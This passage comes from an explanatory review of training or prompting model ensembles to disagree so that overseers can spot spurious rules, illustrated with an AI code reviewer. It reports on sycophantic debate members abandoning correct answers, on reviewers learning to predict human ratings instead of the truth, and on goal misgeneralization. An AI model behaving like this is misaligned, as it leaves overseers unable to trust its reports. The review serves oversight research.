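| Parent and ordinary branch | 1.54210 | 0.00746 | 1.53464 | 1.53476 |
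| Branch with a reward of 0.25 | 1.54318 | 0.00894 | 1.53424 | 1.53446 |
| Branch with a reward of 0.5 | 1.54470 | 0.01101 | 1.53369 | 1.53409 |
| Branch with a reward of 1 | 1.55439 | 0.02042 | 1.53396 | 1.53603 |
| Two independently trained models | 1.54212 | 0.03032 | 1.51179 | 1.51417 |

At a weight of 1, the reward added 0.01296 bits per byte of diversity, which nearly tripled the disagreement between the two models. But it also raised the average member loss by 0.01229. The two changes almost cancelled, so the pooled loss fell by only 0.00067. Since the parent trained as usual, nearly all of the increase in member loss must have come from the branch, whose loss would have risen by about 0.025.

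The independent pair had 0.02286 more diversity than the parent and its ordinary branch, and nearly the same average member loss, so its pooled loss was 0.02284 lower. Almost all of the extra disagreement between independent models improved the pooled prediction, compared with about 5% of the disagreement that the reward added.

A weaker reward did slightly better. At a weight of 0.5, the pooled loss fell by 0.00095, still only 4% of what independent training achieved. The pooling rule also mattered. At a weight of 1, a team that averaged the probabilities in the ordinary way would have predicted worse than with no reward.

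Ravanbakhsh and colleagues repeated the experiment with three larger models, the largest with 50.68 million parameters, keeping the diversity reward at a weight of 1. Across the four sizes, the reward multiplied diversity by 2.3 to 2.7, but higher member loss offset 93% to 106% of the increase. The pooled loss fell slightly at three sizes and rose at one with geometric pooling, but rose at all four with plain averaging.

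Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the added uncertainty comes mainly from weaker members, "which makes the penalty pointless". That is a fair judgment of the pooled prediction. The reward made a larger share of the members' error visible as disagreement, but mostly by increasing their error. They did not report whether the added disagreement fell on the passages where the models were most wrong, so the experiment does not show how well it would work as a warning. Even so, training a second model from the start would have produced more disagreement and better predictions. Branching late saves about 31% of the training work for a pair, but the reward did not make up for what is lost by doing so.

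The ceiling on probabilities is a poor explanation for this result. The researchers estimate that a perfect model would have a loss of about 0.6 bits per byte on this kind of text, so these models had more than 0.9 bits of avoidable error. The branch could still have learned much that its parent had not. It may have been easier for the branch to differ from its parent by predicting badly than by learning something new, especially so late in training.

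These results may not generalise far. The models are tiny by current standards, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained only one parent and one rewarded branch at each size. The small gains and losses in the pooled prediction are close in size to the variation they saw between repeated runs of the same parent. A reward applied from the start of training might also give different results, because the members would not yet have settled on the same way of predicting text.

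Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, rewarded each new model from the beginning for differing from an earlier one, and also found no benefit. He trained small language models on simple stories and tested ensembles of them on Simple English Wikipedia. Ensembles of independently trained models had a loss of 7.68, and three versions of the reward gave 7.66, 7.69 and 7.69, with all differences within the noise. These were the best results after tuning, so stronger rewards may well have done harm.

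Yunis suspected that the reward was part of the problem because it encourages disagreement even when the members are right. So he gave later models extra training on the words that earlier models had predicted badly. The loss was 7.65 or 7.66, which was again no clear improvement. Some of those words may have been impossible to predict, in which case the extra training on them was wasted.

### Pressure on features or on other inputs

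All these rewards act on the members' answers to the training examples. Suteu and Şerban (2026), in *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, point out that the study by Abe and colleagues leaves out pressure on a model's internal features or weights. In their method, the members share one network but differ in how strongly they rely on each of its features, and a single setting controls how many members use each feature. Changing this setting let them trade accuracy against calibration on CIFAR-100. A builder who needs reliable probabilities might accept that trade. But members that share a network can only disagree about the importance of features it has learned, so they cannot reveal a cue that it missed.

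Yunis got closer to that goal in an artificial task. Each image paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, always a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to label the image, but ordinary networks learned only the digits, which are easier. Yunis trained a series of networks and barred each one from using the strongest directions in the weights of its predecessors. Swapping the vehicle didn't change the first networks' answers, but it pushed the error rate of later ones above 60%, so they had learned to use the vehicles.

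The networks that learned to recognise vehicles were less accurate than the first networks, which recognised digits, because vehicles are harder to recognise. In this case, though, the less accurate networks provided disagreement that an overseer could use. A digit reader and a vehicle reader would disagree about a 0 next to a truck because they follow different rules that both fit the training data.

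The method did not work on larger networks. On ImageNet, the barred networks had features about as similar as those of independently trained ones. Yunis then directly penalised similarity between the networks' internal activity. This produced more useful features. A simple classifier that used them reached 35.7% accuracy on a new set of photographs, compared with 29.8% for features from independent networks. In language models, the same penalty brought no improvement. Their internal activity looked different, but their predictions behaved much the same, so members can have different features without having learned different things.

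A simpler way to protect correct answers is to reward disagreement on inputs that have no correct answer. Mehrtens, González and Mukhopadhyay (2022), in *Improving robustness and calibration in ensembles with diversity regularization*, trained ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and rewarded the members for giving unrelated outputs on images of random noise. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs was 93.3%, compared with 93.6% for independent training. On the most heavily corrupted photographs, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.9% and calibration improved.

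Mehrtens and colleagues also tested three rewards that used the training photographs. Two of them produced no gain on corrupted photographs. The third rewarded members only for dividing their probability differently among the wrong classes, which does little harm when they agree on the right one. It improved calibration on corrupted photographs but slightly worsened it on clean ones. The networks were fairly small and each result is an average of three runs, so this is modest evidence that it matters where a reward encourages disagreement. Random noise, however, contains neither animals nor backgrounds, so disagreeing on it does not particularly encourage members to learn a rival rule. Learning one requires inputs on which two plausible rules give different answers.

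## Training models to disagree on unlabelled data to find rival rules

Two rival rules can give the same answers on every training example. A diversity reward on those examples cannot lead a model from one rule to the other, so some methods apply the reward to unlabelled data instead. Unlabelled data are usually much easier to get than correct answers. A software company, for example, constantly produces new code changes but carefully reviews only a few of them.

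Training members to disagree on such unlabelled data is probably the most promising way to enforce diversity. If five reviewers have all learned the easy rule about tests, a sixth trained to disagree with them on new changes might find the better rule that also fits the archive.

Researchers often study this with digit-and-vehicle images like the ones Yunis used, in which every 0 in the training set appears with a car and every 1 with a truck. The test images pair digits and vehicles at random, and the vehicle determines the correct label. Lee et al. and Pagliardini et al. both found that ordinary networks label about 50% of the test images correctly, which is no better than guessing.

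### How DivDis and D-BAT work

The method that Lee and colleagues developed is called DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". It uses one network with several output layers, called heads, which serve as the members of the ensemble. With two heads and the digit-and-vehicle images, it works as follows:

1. Both heads learn to give the correct labels on the training images.
2. At the same time, the loss pushes the heads towards statistically independent answers on unlabelled images, which contain all four combinations of digit and vehicle. Knowing one head's answer should not help to predict the other's.
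3. An optional extra term stops a head from giving nearly every unlabelled image the same label, which would be an easy way to become independent.
4. After training, a person labels a few of the images on which the heads differ most and keeps the head that gets more of them right.

D-BAT, the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, trains separate networks one after another. The first gets ordinary training. The second learns the same labels but is penalized for agreeing with the first on unlabelled images, and any later network is penalized for agreeing with each of its predecessors. The researchers found that training all the networks at once was less stable. It also tended to produce more complicated rules and to lose the simplest one, which may be correct.

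D-BAT is based on a worst-case argument. If the correct rule is one of those that fit the training data, the first model's error rate on new inputs cannot be higher than its rate of disagreement with the fitting rule that disagrees with it most. If that rule disagrees with the first model on 30% of new code changes, the model is wrong on at most 30% of them. An overseer would value this limit because it requires no new labels, but it holds only if training finds the rule that disagrees most.

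### Opposite answers or independent answers

For labels with two options, the loss of D-BAT's second model is

loss on labelled images + α × agreement on unlabelled images

agreement = −log[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to "truck", and α sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the models would give different answers if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. If the first model reports 0.9, the second model's penalty depends on its own report like this:

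| First model | Second model | Chance of different answers | Agreement penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the second model confidently predicts the opposite of the first. If the first model outputs a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 whatever the second model predicts, so D-BAT encourages disagreement most strongly on inputs where the first model is confident.

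DivDis measures dependence across many inputs instead. It compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were independent. The difference, called mutual information, is zero for independent heads. Suppose the first model reports 0.9 on half of the unlabelled images and 0.1 on the other half, and the second model also reports only 0.9 or 0.1. The two methods then rank three possible second models differently:

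| Second model's answers | D-BAT's penalty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same as the first model's | 1.71 | 0.22 |
| The same on a random half of the images | 0.96 | 0 |
| Always the opposite | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Lee and colleagues chose independence because a model that always contradicts another may be using the same features. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that mutual information can miss a real rival rule. If the unlabelled images contain only zeros with trucks and ones with cars, a model that reads the digit and a model that reads the vehicle contradict each other on every image. DivDis would treat these models as completely dependent, even though they are the pair we want.

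Both objections are correct, but for different unlabelled data. Opposition is the right training target when the first rule fails on every unlabelled input, and independence is right when it fails on half of them.

### Evidence that the methods find better rules

Pagliardini and colleagues compared D-BAT with ordinary training on several kinds of image. The unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images in one setting, and from a different source in a harder one. In the harder version of the digit-and-vehicle test, for example, the unlabelled images paired digits with animals and other objects but never with cars or trucks.

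| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing (label follows clothing) | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle (label follows vehicle) | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours in tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Water birds and land birds | 86.0% | 88.7% | not tested |

Each accuracy is for the better of two models, which the researchers picked using labelled validation images. The first two rows show most clearly that the second model learned a different rule, because a model that relied on the digits could not have scored much above 50%. On photographs of household objects, D-BAT's accuracy was not clearly different from a single model's.

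The tumour result is impressive because the images come from real hospitals and nobody designed the spurious cues. But the best value of α on that task was one millionth, a weight so small that it leaves some doubt about how much of the gain came from the disagreement.

DivDis had similar successes. It was right more than 75% of the time in Lee and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle test. They also altered the bird photographs so that every water bird in the training set appeared on water and every land bird on land. DivDis reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of bird and background a model handles worst, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two.

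Using labels to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised worst-group accuracy only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned to recognise the birds reliably. The improvement came mainly from the disagreement training, which produced a better rule to choose.

DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on tumours from a new hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that also used unlabelled images. It did less well at recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, where the spurious cue, gender, was strong but not perfect. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%, against 81.1% for a method that gives more weight to examples an earlier model got wrong. That method needs some training examples that break the spurious rule, so DivDis seems most useful when there are none.

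Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers, but Lee and colleagues included one language task, in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts, follows from or is neutral towards another. They arranged the training data so that a negation word such as "never" always signalled a contradiction. Across this task and two image tasks, DivDis outperformed established methods for handling spurious cues by up to 35 percentage points on the worst group. It is much less clear how well the approach would work for large language models that review code.

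### Disagreeing on hard training examples

Unlabelled data that separate the rules may be difficult to find for a large, varied dataset. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, avoid the need for them by using the training examples themselves. (OOD means "out of distribution", that is, unlike the training data.) Their method applies D-BAT's penalty to the training images but concentrates it on the ones that the ensemble finds hard:

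weight of an example = its loss / (average loss in the batch)²

Suppose the ensemble has losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7 on a batch of four images. The average loss is 0.5, so the three easy images each get a weight of 0.4 and the hard one gets 6.8. The average weight in a batch is 1 divided by the average loss, so it is small early in training, when losses are high and do not yet distinguish hard images from easy ones, and grows as the ensemble improves.

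To reduce computation enough to run on ImageNet, the method compares only one random pair of members per batch and trains only the last two layers of a network pretrained on other images.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested their ensembles on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other artistic versions of familiar objects. A single model classified 44.7% of the images correctly, an ensemble of five diversified members 48.7%, and an ensemble of fifty 53.8%. An ensemble of fifty ordinary members with varied training settings reached 48.5%. Five-member ensembles trained with D-BAT and DivDis reached only 45.2% and 41.8%, even though they used unlabelled images from ImageNet-R.

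The gain came from pooling, though. When only the best single member was used for each test set, the method was only about as good as ordinary ensembles, so there is little sign that any one member had found a much better rule.

Hard training examples are also a poor substitute for unlabelled data when the spurious rule fits perfectly. The digit rule and the vehicle rule never disagree on a training image, so members that disagree on one cannot be following these two rules. The weighting could make this worse. If the average loss fell to 0.01, the average weight would be 100, and the penalty would apply strongly to images that every member already labelled correctly.

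In an extreme case from the same experiments, Rubinstein and colleagues selected one version of the ensemble for how well disagreement among its members detected slightly corrupted photographs. Its five members gave five different answers to almost every ordinary photograph, and their pooled accuracy on these was 1.0%. Another version, selected for detecting unfamiliar kinds of object, gave an average of 1.36 distinct answers per ordinary photograph and had an accuracy of 82.9%.

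### When the second rule is the first one reversed

A method that finds a real rival rule on one set of unlabelled images may not find one on another. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) examined how the two methods depend on the unlabelled data, starting with an example simple enough to solve by hand.

Each input is a point in a square. The correct rule is "yes" in the right half and "no" in the left, and the spurious rule is "yes" in the lower half and "no" in the upper. The labelled points lie only in the upper-left quarter, where both rules give "no", and in the lower-right quarter, where both give "yes". Every model draws one straight boundary through the centre, and the first model has learned the spurious rule.

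Suppose the unlabelled points all lie in the other two quarters, where the spurious rule is always wrong. D-BAT pushes the second model to contradict the first there, so the second should answer "yes" in the upper right and "no" in the lower left. Two straight boundaries do this, the correct rule and the spurious rule with its answers swapped. The swapped rule gets every labelled point wrong, so the training labels exclude it and D-BAT finds the correct rule.

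DivDis trains the second model to agree with the first on half of these points. For a fair comparison, Benoit and colleagues used a version of DivDis that also trains its members one after another. The boundary that meets this target and still fits the labels runs diagonally through the two unlabelled quarters. This rule is right on all of the labelled quarters and half of the rest, so its accuracy over the whole square is 75%.

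The outcome changes if the unlabelled points cover the whole square evenly, so that the spurious rule is right on half of them:

| Spurious rule's accuracy on the unlabelled points | D-BAT's second rule | DivDis's second rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Correct rule (100% accurate over the square) | Diagonal rule (75%) |
| 50% | Spurious rule reversed (50%) | Correct rule (100%) |

If the unlabelled points are evenly spread, the correct rule agrees with the spurious one on exactly half of them, which is what DivDis rewards. D-BAT still rewards disagreement on every point, and the only rule that disagrees with the spurious rule on every point is that same rule with its answers reversed. An overseer would see two reviewers disagree completely, even though both rely on the same spurious cue.

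The reversed rule gets every labelled point wrong, even though D-BAT is supposed to fit the labels. This result depends on the proof's assumption that models give only probabilities of 0 or 1. If the second model agrees with the first on even one unlabelled point, the probability that their answers differ there is 0 and the penalty is infinite. No finite loss on the labelled points can outweigh that, so the second model reverses the rule for any positive α.

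The argument works only if the loss on the labelled points stays finite. With cross-entropy, a certain but wrong answer on a labelled point also gives an infinite loss, and we can't tell which of two infinite losses is lower. Benoit and colleagues report that the reversal also happens in practice, where probabilities lie between 0 and 1, if α is large enough.

A short calculation shows how large that might be. Consider a second model flexible enough to choose its answer in each quarter separately, and let p be the probability it gives to the correct answer in the two labelled quarters. The labels push p up. Half of the unlabelled points also lie in these quarters, and they push p down because the first model is right there. If the first model is certain, the loss for these quarters is

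−log p − (α/2) log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 1/(1 + α/2). With α = 0.1, the second model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95, so it still gets the labelled points right. With α = 2, the probability falls to 0.5. With α = 5, the value that Benoit and colleagues used for D-BAT in their main image tests, it is 0.29, and the second model gets the labelled points wrong.

A builder can detect a complete reversal by checking the second model on labelled examples. A smaller α also helps, and Pagliardini and colleagues recommend one when the unlabelled data resemble the training data. Even so, the second model may not learn the correct rule, because with a small α it may stay close to the first.

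### Reversals that pass every check on the training data

A second model can also keep the spurious rule on the training data and reverse it only elsewhere. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) describe a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel always happens to be red. The network may have learned the intended rule, or it may equally have learned to give the intended answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training photographs perfectly.

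D-BAT rewards rules of this second kind. Suppose the training and unlabelled images differ in some easily visible way. A second network can detect which set an image belongs to, copy the first network's answer on training images, and reverse it on unlabelled ones. It is then very accurate on the labelled data and disagrees with the first network as much as possible on the unlabelled data, without having learned anything about vehicles.

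Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that this failure occurs when telling the two sets apart is easier than learning a new feature. They also found that larger networks needed a smaller α, and suggest that such networks can find shortcuts to disagreement more easily. Requiring independence, as DivDis does, would not solve the problem either, because a head that reversed the first head's answers on a random-looking half of the unlabelled images would also meet that requirement.

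In code review, the archive might contain only changes from previous years, while the unlabelled changes are from this month. The name of a recently released library could then have the same role as the yellow pixel. The second reviewer would do well on the archive and contradict the first on almost every new change.

Such rules also weaken the worst-case argument for D-BAT. Large neural networks can represent almost any rule, including one that fits all the training data and reverses the first model's answers on everything else. The upper bound on the first model's error rate is then 100%, which is uninformative. D-BAT works when training tends to find natural rules rather than artificial reversals, and the disagreement penalty does not create that tendency.

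### How much depends on the data and the model

Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern as in the square example when they used real images and varied how often digits and vehicles kept their usual pairing in the unlabelled data. D-BAT did best when the digit rule was always wrong on the unlabelled images, and DivDis did best when it was right on half of them. At other proportions, accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower. The pattern remained even when they chose the best α separately for each set of unlabelled images.

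The effect was smaller on celebrity photographs, where the models had to recognise hair colour and gender was the spurious cue. D-BAT was 84.6% accurate when the spurious rule was always wrong on the unlabelled photographs and 82.8% accurate when it was right on half of them. DivDis was 84.8% and 86.1% accurate in the same two cases. The choice between opposition and independence may therefore matter less on realistic data than on the artificial images. When the spurious rule was always right, the accuracy of both methods fell to about 74%.

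These methods are hardest to use for oversight when the spurious rule is usually right. Suppose one reviewer judges code changes by whether they include tests, and its verdict is correct on 90% of new changes. A second reviewer that used the correct rule would agree with it on 90% of them. D-BAT would penalise the second reviewer for nearly all of its answers, and DivDis would penalise it for agreeing much more often than chance.

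Benoit and colleagues suggest either collecting unlabelled data on which the spurious rule has a suitable error rate, or estimating that rate and mixing the two kinds of penalty accordingly. Both remedies require knowing roughly how often the first model is wrong on new inputs, which is much of what an overseer hoped to learn from the ensemble. Someone who already suspects the rule about tests could gather changes that include tests and remove safety checks, but this is impossible for a cue nobody has thought of.

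A network's design and pretraining (its training before it sees the task) matter about as much as the data. Benoit and colleagues ran both methods with various designs and kinds of pretraining. On the altered bird photographs and the household objects, the second-best choice was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best. No network was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not predict which would do well.

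Another experiment shows why there may be no choice of network or unlabelled data that works well in general. Its training data contained two shortcuts that both fit the labels, and a simple network tends to learn one while a ResNet-18 tends to learn the other. The experiment ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled images, and each time the method worked for the network whose shortcut was always wrong on those images. When this was the simple network's shortcut, the simple network reached 89.2% and the ResNet 56.7%. When it was the ResNet's, the simple network reached 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%.

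### More members do not guarantee a better rule

Benoit and colleagues found that training more members, to give the ensemble more chances of finding the correct rule, did not help when the network was unsuitable. They tested this with the second-best network for each method. On the altered bird photographs, the worst-group accuracy of D-BAT's best member was 57.1% whether the ensemble had two, three, four or five members. For DivDis, it fell from 49.4% with two to 48.4% with five. The household objects showed no gain either, and DivDis got worse when they increased the number of heads to as many as 64.

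The number of useful members probably depends on the number of cues. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on images made of four parts (a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a vehicle or other object), each of which was enough to predict the label. With four heads instead of two, the best accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.1% using house numbers alone and from 62.5% to 66.1% using clothing alone. Using the photographs of objects, the most difficult part, it rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, where guessing gives 50%.

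Having many models that disagree also doesn't guarantee that any of them is accurate. Suppose four new code changes are all safe. Six reviewers each approve a different pair of changes and reject the other two, and a seventh reviewer rejects all four. Any two reviewers agree on at most half of the changes, so the panel looks very diverse, but no reviewer is right about more than half of them.

Benoit and colleagues prove a general version of this. For suitable sets of N unlabelled inputs, there can be 2N − 1 rules that are no better than guessing, any two of which agree on at most half of the inputs. Training will not necessarily find such useless rules, but the result implies that disagreement cannot be the whole explanation when DivDis or D-BAT succeeds. The networks must also tend to learn meaningful features, such as the shape of a bird.

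### Choosing between rival rules

Once an ensemble contains two real rules, somebody has to decide which to trust. The training data cannot help, because both rules fit them. Aaronson and colleagues trace this difficulty to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we cannot tell from these observations alone what colour emeralds will be in 2031.

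One way to choose between rival rules is to prefer simpler ones. Aaronson and colleagues define simplicity as using few features. The rule that emeralds are green depends only on the kind of stone, while the grue rule also depends on the date. The same preference favours an ordinary cat-and-dog classifier over one that checks the colour of a pixel. They prove that, with enough training examples, a rule that uses few features and fits the training data will also work on new data. The features used by the learned rule or the correct rule must have the same distribution in the new data as in the training data, but the new data may differ in any other way.

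This condition fails for the digit-and-vehicle images. Digits and vehicles always matched in training but not afterwards, so their joint distribution has changed. Counting features doesn't help to choose between the rules either, since each rule uses one. A preference for simplicity can exclude artificial reversals, but it may also favour the digit over the vehicle, or the presence of tests over a careful trace of user input.

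A more direct solution is to obtain correct labels for inputs on which the members disagree. When two members give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so each label favours one member. Lee and colleagues found that a single label was enough to pick the better head on the digit-and-vehicle images. Labelling images at random is less efficient, because the heads agree on many of them. On the altered bird photographs and a similar celebrity task, DivDis did better with 4 labels than two methods of fine-tuning an ordinary network did with 128.

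Most members follow their rule imperfectly, so it is safer to collect more labels. Suppose the better of two members is right on 70% of the inputs they disagree about. The label on one random disputed input then identifies the better member 70% of the time, and the majority of fifteen labels identifies it about 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues used sixteen labels in most of their tests on real images. For code review, an expert might investigate sixteen disputed changes thoroughly, which is a modest amount of work if the result guides thousands of later reviews.

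However, labels can only be used to choose among the rules the ensemble has found. Benoit and colleagues' results already assume that someone always picks the best member, so the drops of 20 and 30 points would remain even with unlimited labels for making that choice.

The same problem arises for AI systems that pursue goals, where researchers call it goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" earns almost as much reward in training as "go to the cheese". If rewards range from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible, training can produce a mouse that always goes to the corner, as long as the cheese is elsewhere in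 no more than 1% of the mazes.

Their solution is to have a second program choose the mazes with the highest regret, which is the difference between the most reward the mouse could have got and the reward it got. If the mouse ignores the cheese, this program moves the cheese away from the corner, and such mazes become common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a mouse whose worst-case regret is nearly as low as possible must do nearly as well as possible under the true goal after conditions change. In their experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training, although they sometimes failed.

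This resembles labelling disputed images, because both approaches focus on situations where the rival rules give different results. However, the proof assumes that the builders can train on those situations and that the reward there is reliable. D-BAT and DivDis need no reward or label to create a disagreement, but this also means they cannot identify which side is right.

The problem is harder when the people who supply the labels can be mistaken. A model that reviews code might have learned to report whether a change is safe, but the same feedback also fits the rule of reporting whether a human expert would judge it safe. These rules differ only where the expert would be wrong, so if they disagree about a subtle vulnerability and the same expert supplies the deciding label, the label will favour the second rule.

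*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result about training AI systems to report what they believe. No training strategy that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct, because the system may instead learn to give answers that humans would rate as true. The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so honest systems may still be common. An ensemble could help by containing both the honest rule and the rule that predicts human ratings, and revealing where they differ. Choosing between them would still require better evidence than the expert's usual judgement, such as an actual attack on the code.

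Another option is to inspect the members, which the theorem does not cover because inspection does not rely on their behaviour alone. For the digit-and-vehicle images, Lee and colleagues made heat maps showing which parts of an image influence each head. On a training image that both heads labelled correctly, one map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. Someone who knows that the label should depend on the vehicle can choose the right head from that one image, without new labels.

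## Telling language models to disagree

A builder who cannot retrain a language model can still tell it to disagree. An instruction takes a few lines of text and works even on models available only as an online service. But it leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it cannot teach the model a rule that training never taught it. The instruction may get the model to search harder for problems it can find, or it may change only the model's verdict.

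Instructions to disagree vary in whether they leave a model free to agree. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, told their "troublemaker" members to put accuracy first, even if that meant disagreeing. Under the hostile instruction in Qian's debates, members had to look for weaknesses but could agree with an argument that survived their attempt to refute it. Other instructions don't allow agreement. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025), in *RedDebate*, used a "devil" that rejects every answer it sees, safe or not. A debate template in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows a second model the first one's answer and adds, "You disagree with my answer." A model that obeys such an instruction objects to right answers as readily as to wrong ones.

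### How an order to object weakens a warning

The code reviewer objects to 60% of unsafe changes and 5% of safe ones, so each objection makes the odds that the change is unsafe twelve times as high. Suppose an instruction makes it also object to some of the changes it would otherwise have approved, chosen regardless of whether they are safe.

| Share of approvals turned into objections | Objects to unsafe changes | Objects to safe changes | Each objection multiplies the odds by |
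|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| 10% | 64% | 14.5% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 80% | 52.5% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Even mild pressure to disagree removes most of the information in an objection, because the reviewer rarely objected to safe changes without it. At 100%, the reviewer objected to every change, so the overseer could predict each objection before the reviewer had read the code.

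An instruction that makes the reviewer look harder might instead lead it to object to 80% of unsafe changes and 10% of safe ones. Each objection would then multiply the odds that a change is unsafe by only eight, but the reviewer would miss half as many unsafe changes as before. Many overseers would accept that tradeoff. An overseer who knows only that objections have become more frequent can't tell which kind of instruction they have written.

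A model can also sound more disagreeable without changing its answer. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gave a Qwen model various personas by shifting its internal activity, and checked whether they made it reject true claims. With a skeptic or a judge persona, the model gave the correct fact on all 16 test claims, half of them true and half false. With a devil's advocate persona, three cases remained unresolved. The skeptic answered both a false claim and a matter of opinion with "I must respectfully disagree," but its recorded choice on the opinion was the same as without the persona. Sixteen claims are too few to show that a skeptic persona is safe, but the example is a good reason to record a reviewer's verdict separately from its tone.

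One remedy is to stop treating a compulsory objection as a signal. *iMAD* (2025) uses a prompt that makes a model answer a question, argue against its own answer, and then report its confidence in both positions. An overseer learns nothing from the presence of the counterargument, because it always appears. The two confidence scores can still vary with the counterargument's strength, although a model may be confident and wrong.

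### Fifty opinion questions in three tones

Qian's September 2026 debates show how much of the disagreement comes from the instruction. Committees of two or three members debated questions from international surveys. Some committees were copies of one OpenAI model, some were different OpenAI models, and some were models from different developers. Each member first answered alone, then replied to the others' arguments, with a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction for each reply. It also reported how far it agreed with the argument and which answer it now preferred.

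The models strongly agreed with each other in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, but in only 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones. With no tone instruction, the range was 64.7–92.4%, so these models mostly agreed by default, as expected given how similar language models are.

Hostility seldom produced outright opposition, and only 9 of 7,797 replies reported strong disagreement. In two-member committees made up of copies of one model, most hostile replies (71.3%) still leaned towards agreement, while members from different developers leaned towards disagreement in 43.7% of hostile replies. A separate model graded the replies without seeing the instructions or the members' own labels, and its ratings matched those labels 82% to 92% of the time. The tone had therefore changed what members wrote as well as how they labelled it.

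Telling language models to disagree barely changed their answers. Members' final choices matched their initial ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. In one hostile exchange, two models rejected the statement that a university education matters more for boys than for girls. One attacked two of the other's reasons, including the claim that university is a fundamental right. The other conceded that point, rewrote its reasoning and kept its answer. The criticism was useful, but an overseer would be wrong to count the exchange as doubt about the answer.

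The hostile tone had left models free to agree, but in a supplementary study Qian ordered some to disagree. At selected points in the debates between models from different developers, Qian privately instructed one model to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering, without the other model knowing. Qian compared 300 of these cases with what had happened at the same points in the original debates.

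| | Original debate | Forced disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger reports strong agreement | 52.3% | 0% |
| Recipient reports strong agreement | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Recipient leans towards disagreement | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Recipient changes its answer | 6.4% | 7.7% |

The first row is the study's clearest example of manufactured disagreement. More than half the time, the challenger had strongly agreed with the message it now opposed, and only the instruction had changed. The second and third rows show that the disagreement spread. Recipients that were not told to disagree also became much more critical, so one manufactured objection can make a panel look divided in two places.

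Qian did not measure answer quality, which would have been difficult because opinion questions have no correct answers. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether hostile objections were directed at weaker arguments or whether members were right to keep their answers. The study shows that the number of objections depends heavily on the prompt, so an overseer cannot compare two panels by how often their members object unless both panels have the same instructions.

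Members did sometimes change their minds, usually after conceding a point. In one case, a model that had called homosexuality "not a moral issue" switched to "morally acceptable" after another pointed out how people ordinarily understand the survey question. Qian suspects such changes are rare because the members work from the same prompt and similar knowledge, and recommends giving them different information or tools instead of different attitudes. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

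### Members that abandon correct answers

Builders have good reason to ask for dissent, because language models often agree when they shouldn't. Yao and colleagues studied this in debates among two or three models on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They took the debates that began with the models disagreeing and at least one of them right, and counted how many ended without all of them right.

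On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, two copies of a Llama model failed in 86% of these cases and two copies of a Qwen model in 82%. The failure rate would be 50% if one member, chosen by coin flip, always adopted the other's answer. Groups of three failed less often, in 49% of cases for Llama and 43% for Qwen.

These rates overstate the problem for an overseer, because debates that end in disagreement also count as failures. Unlike a unanimous wrong answer, disagreement would still alert a human.

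Yao and colleagues attribute the failures to sycophancy, here meaning excessive agreement with other members. Members that abandoned correct answers more often also had higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.90. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the two measures overlap. Another language model assigned the sycophancy scores, following instructions to look for members that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning.

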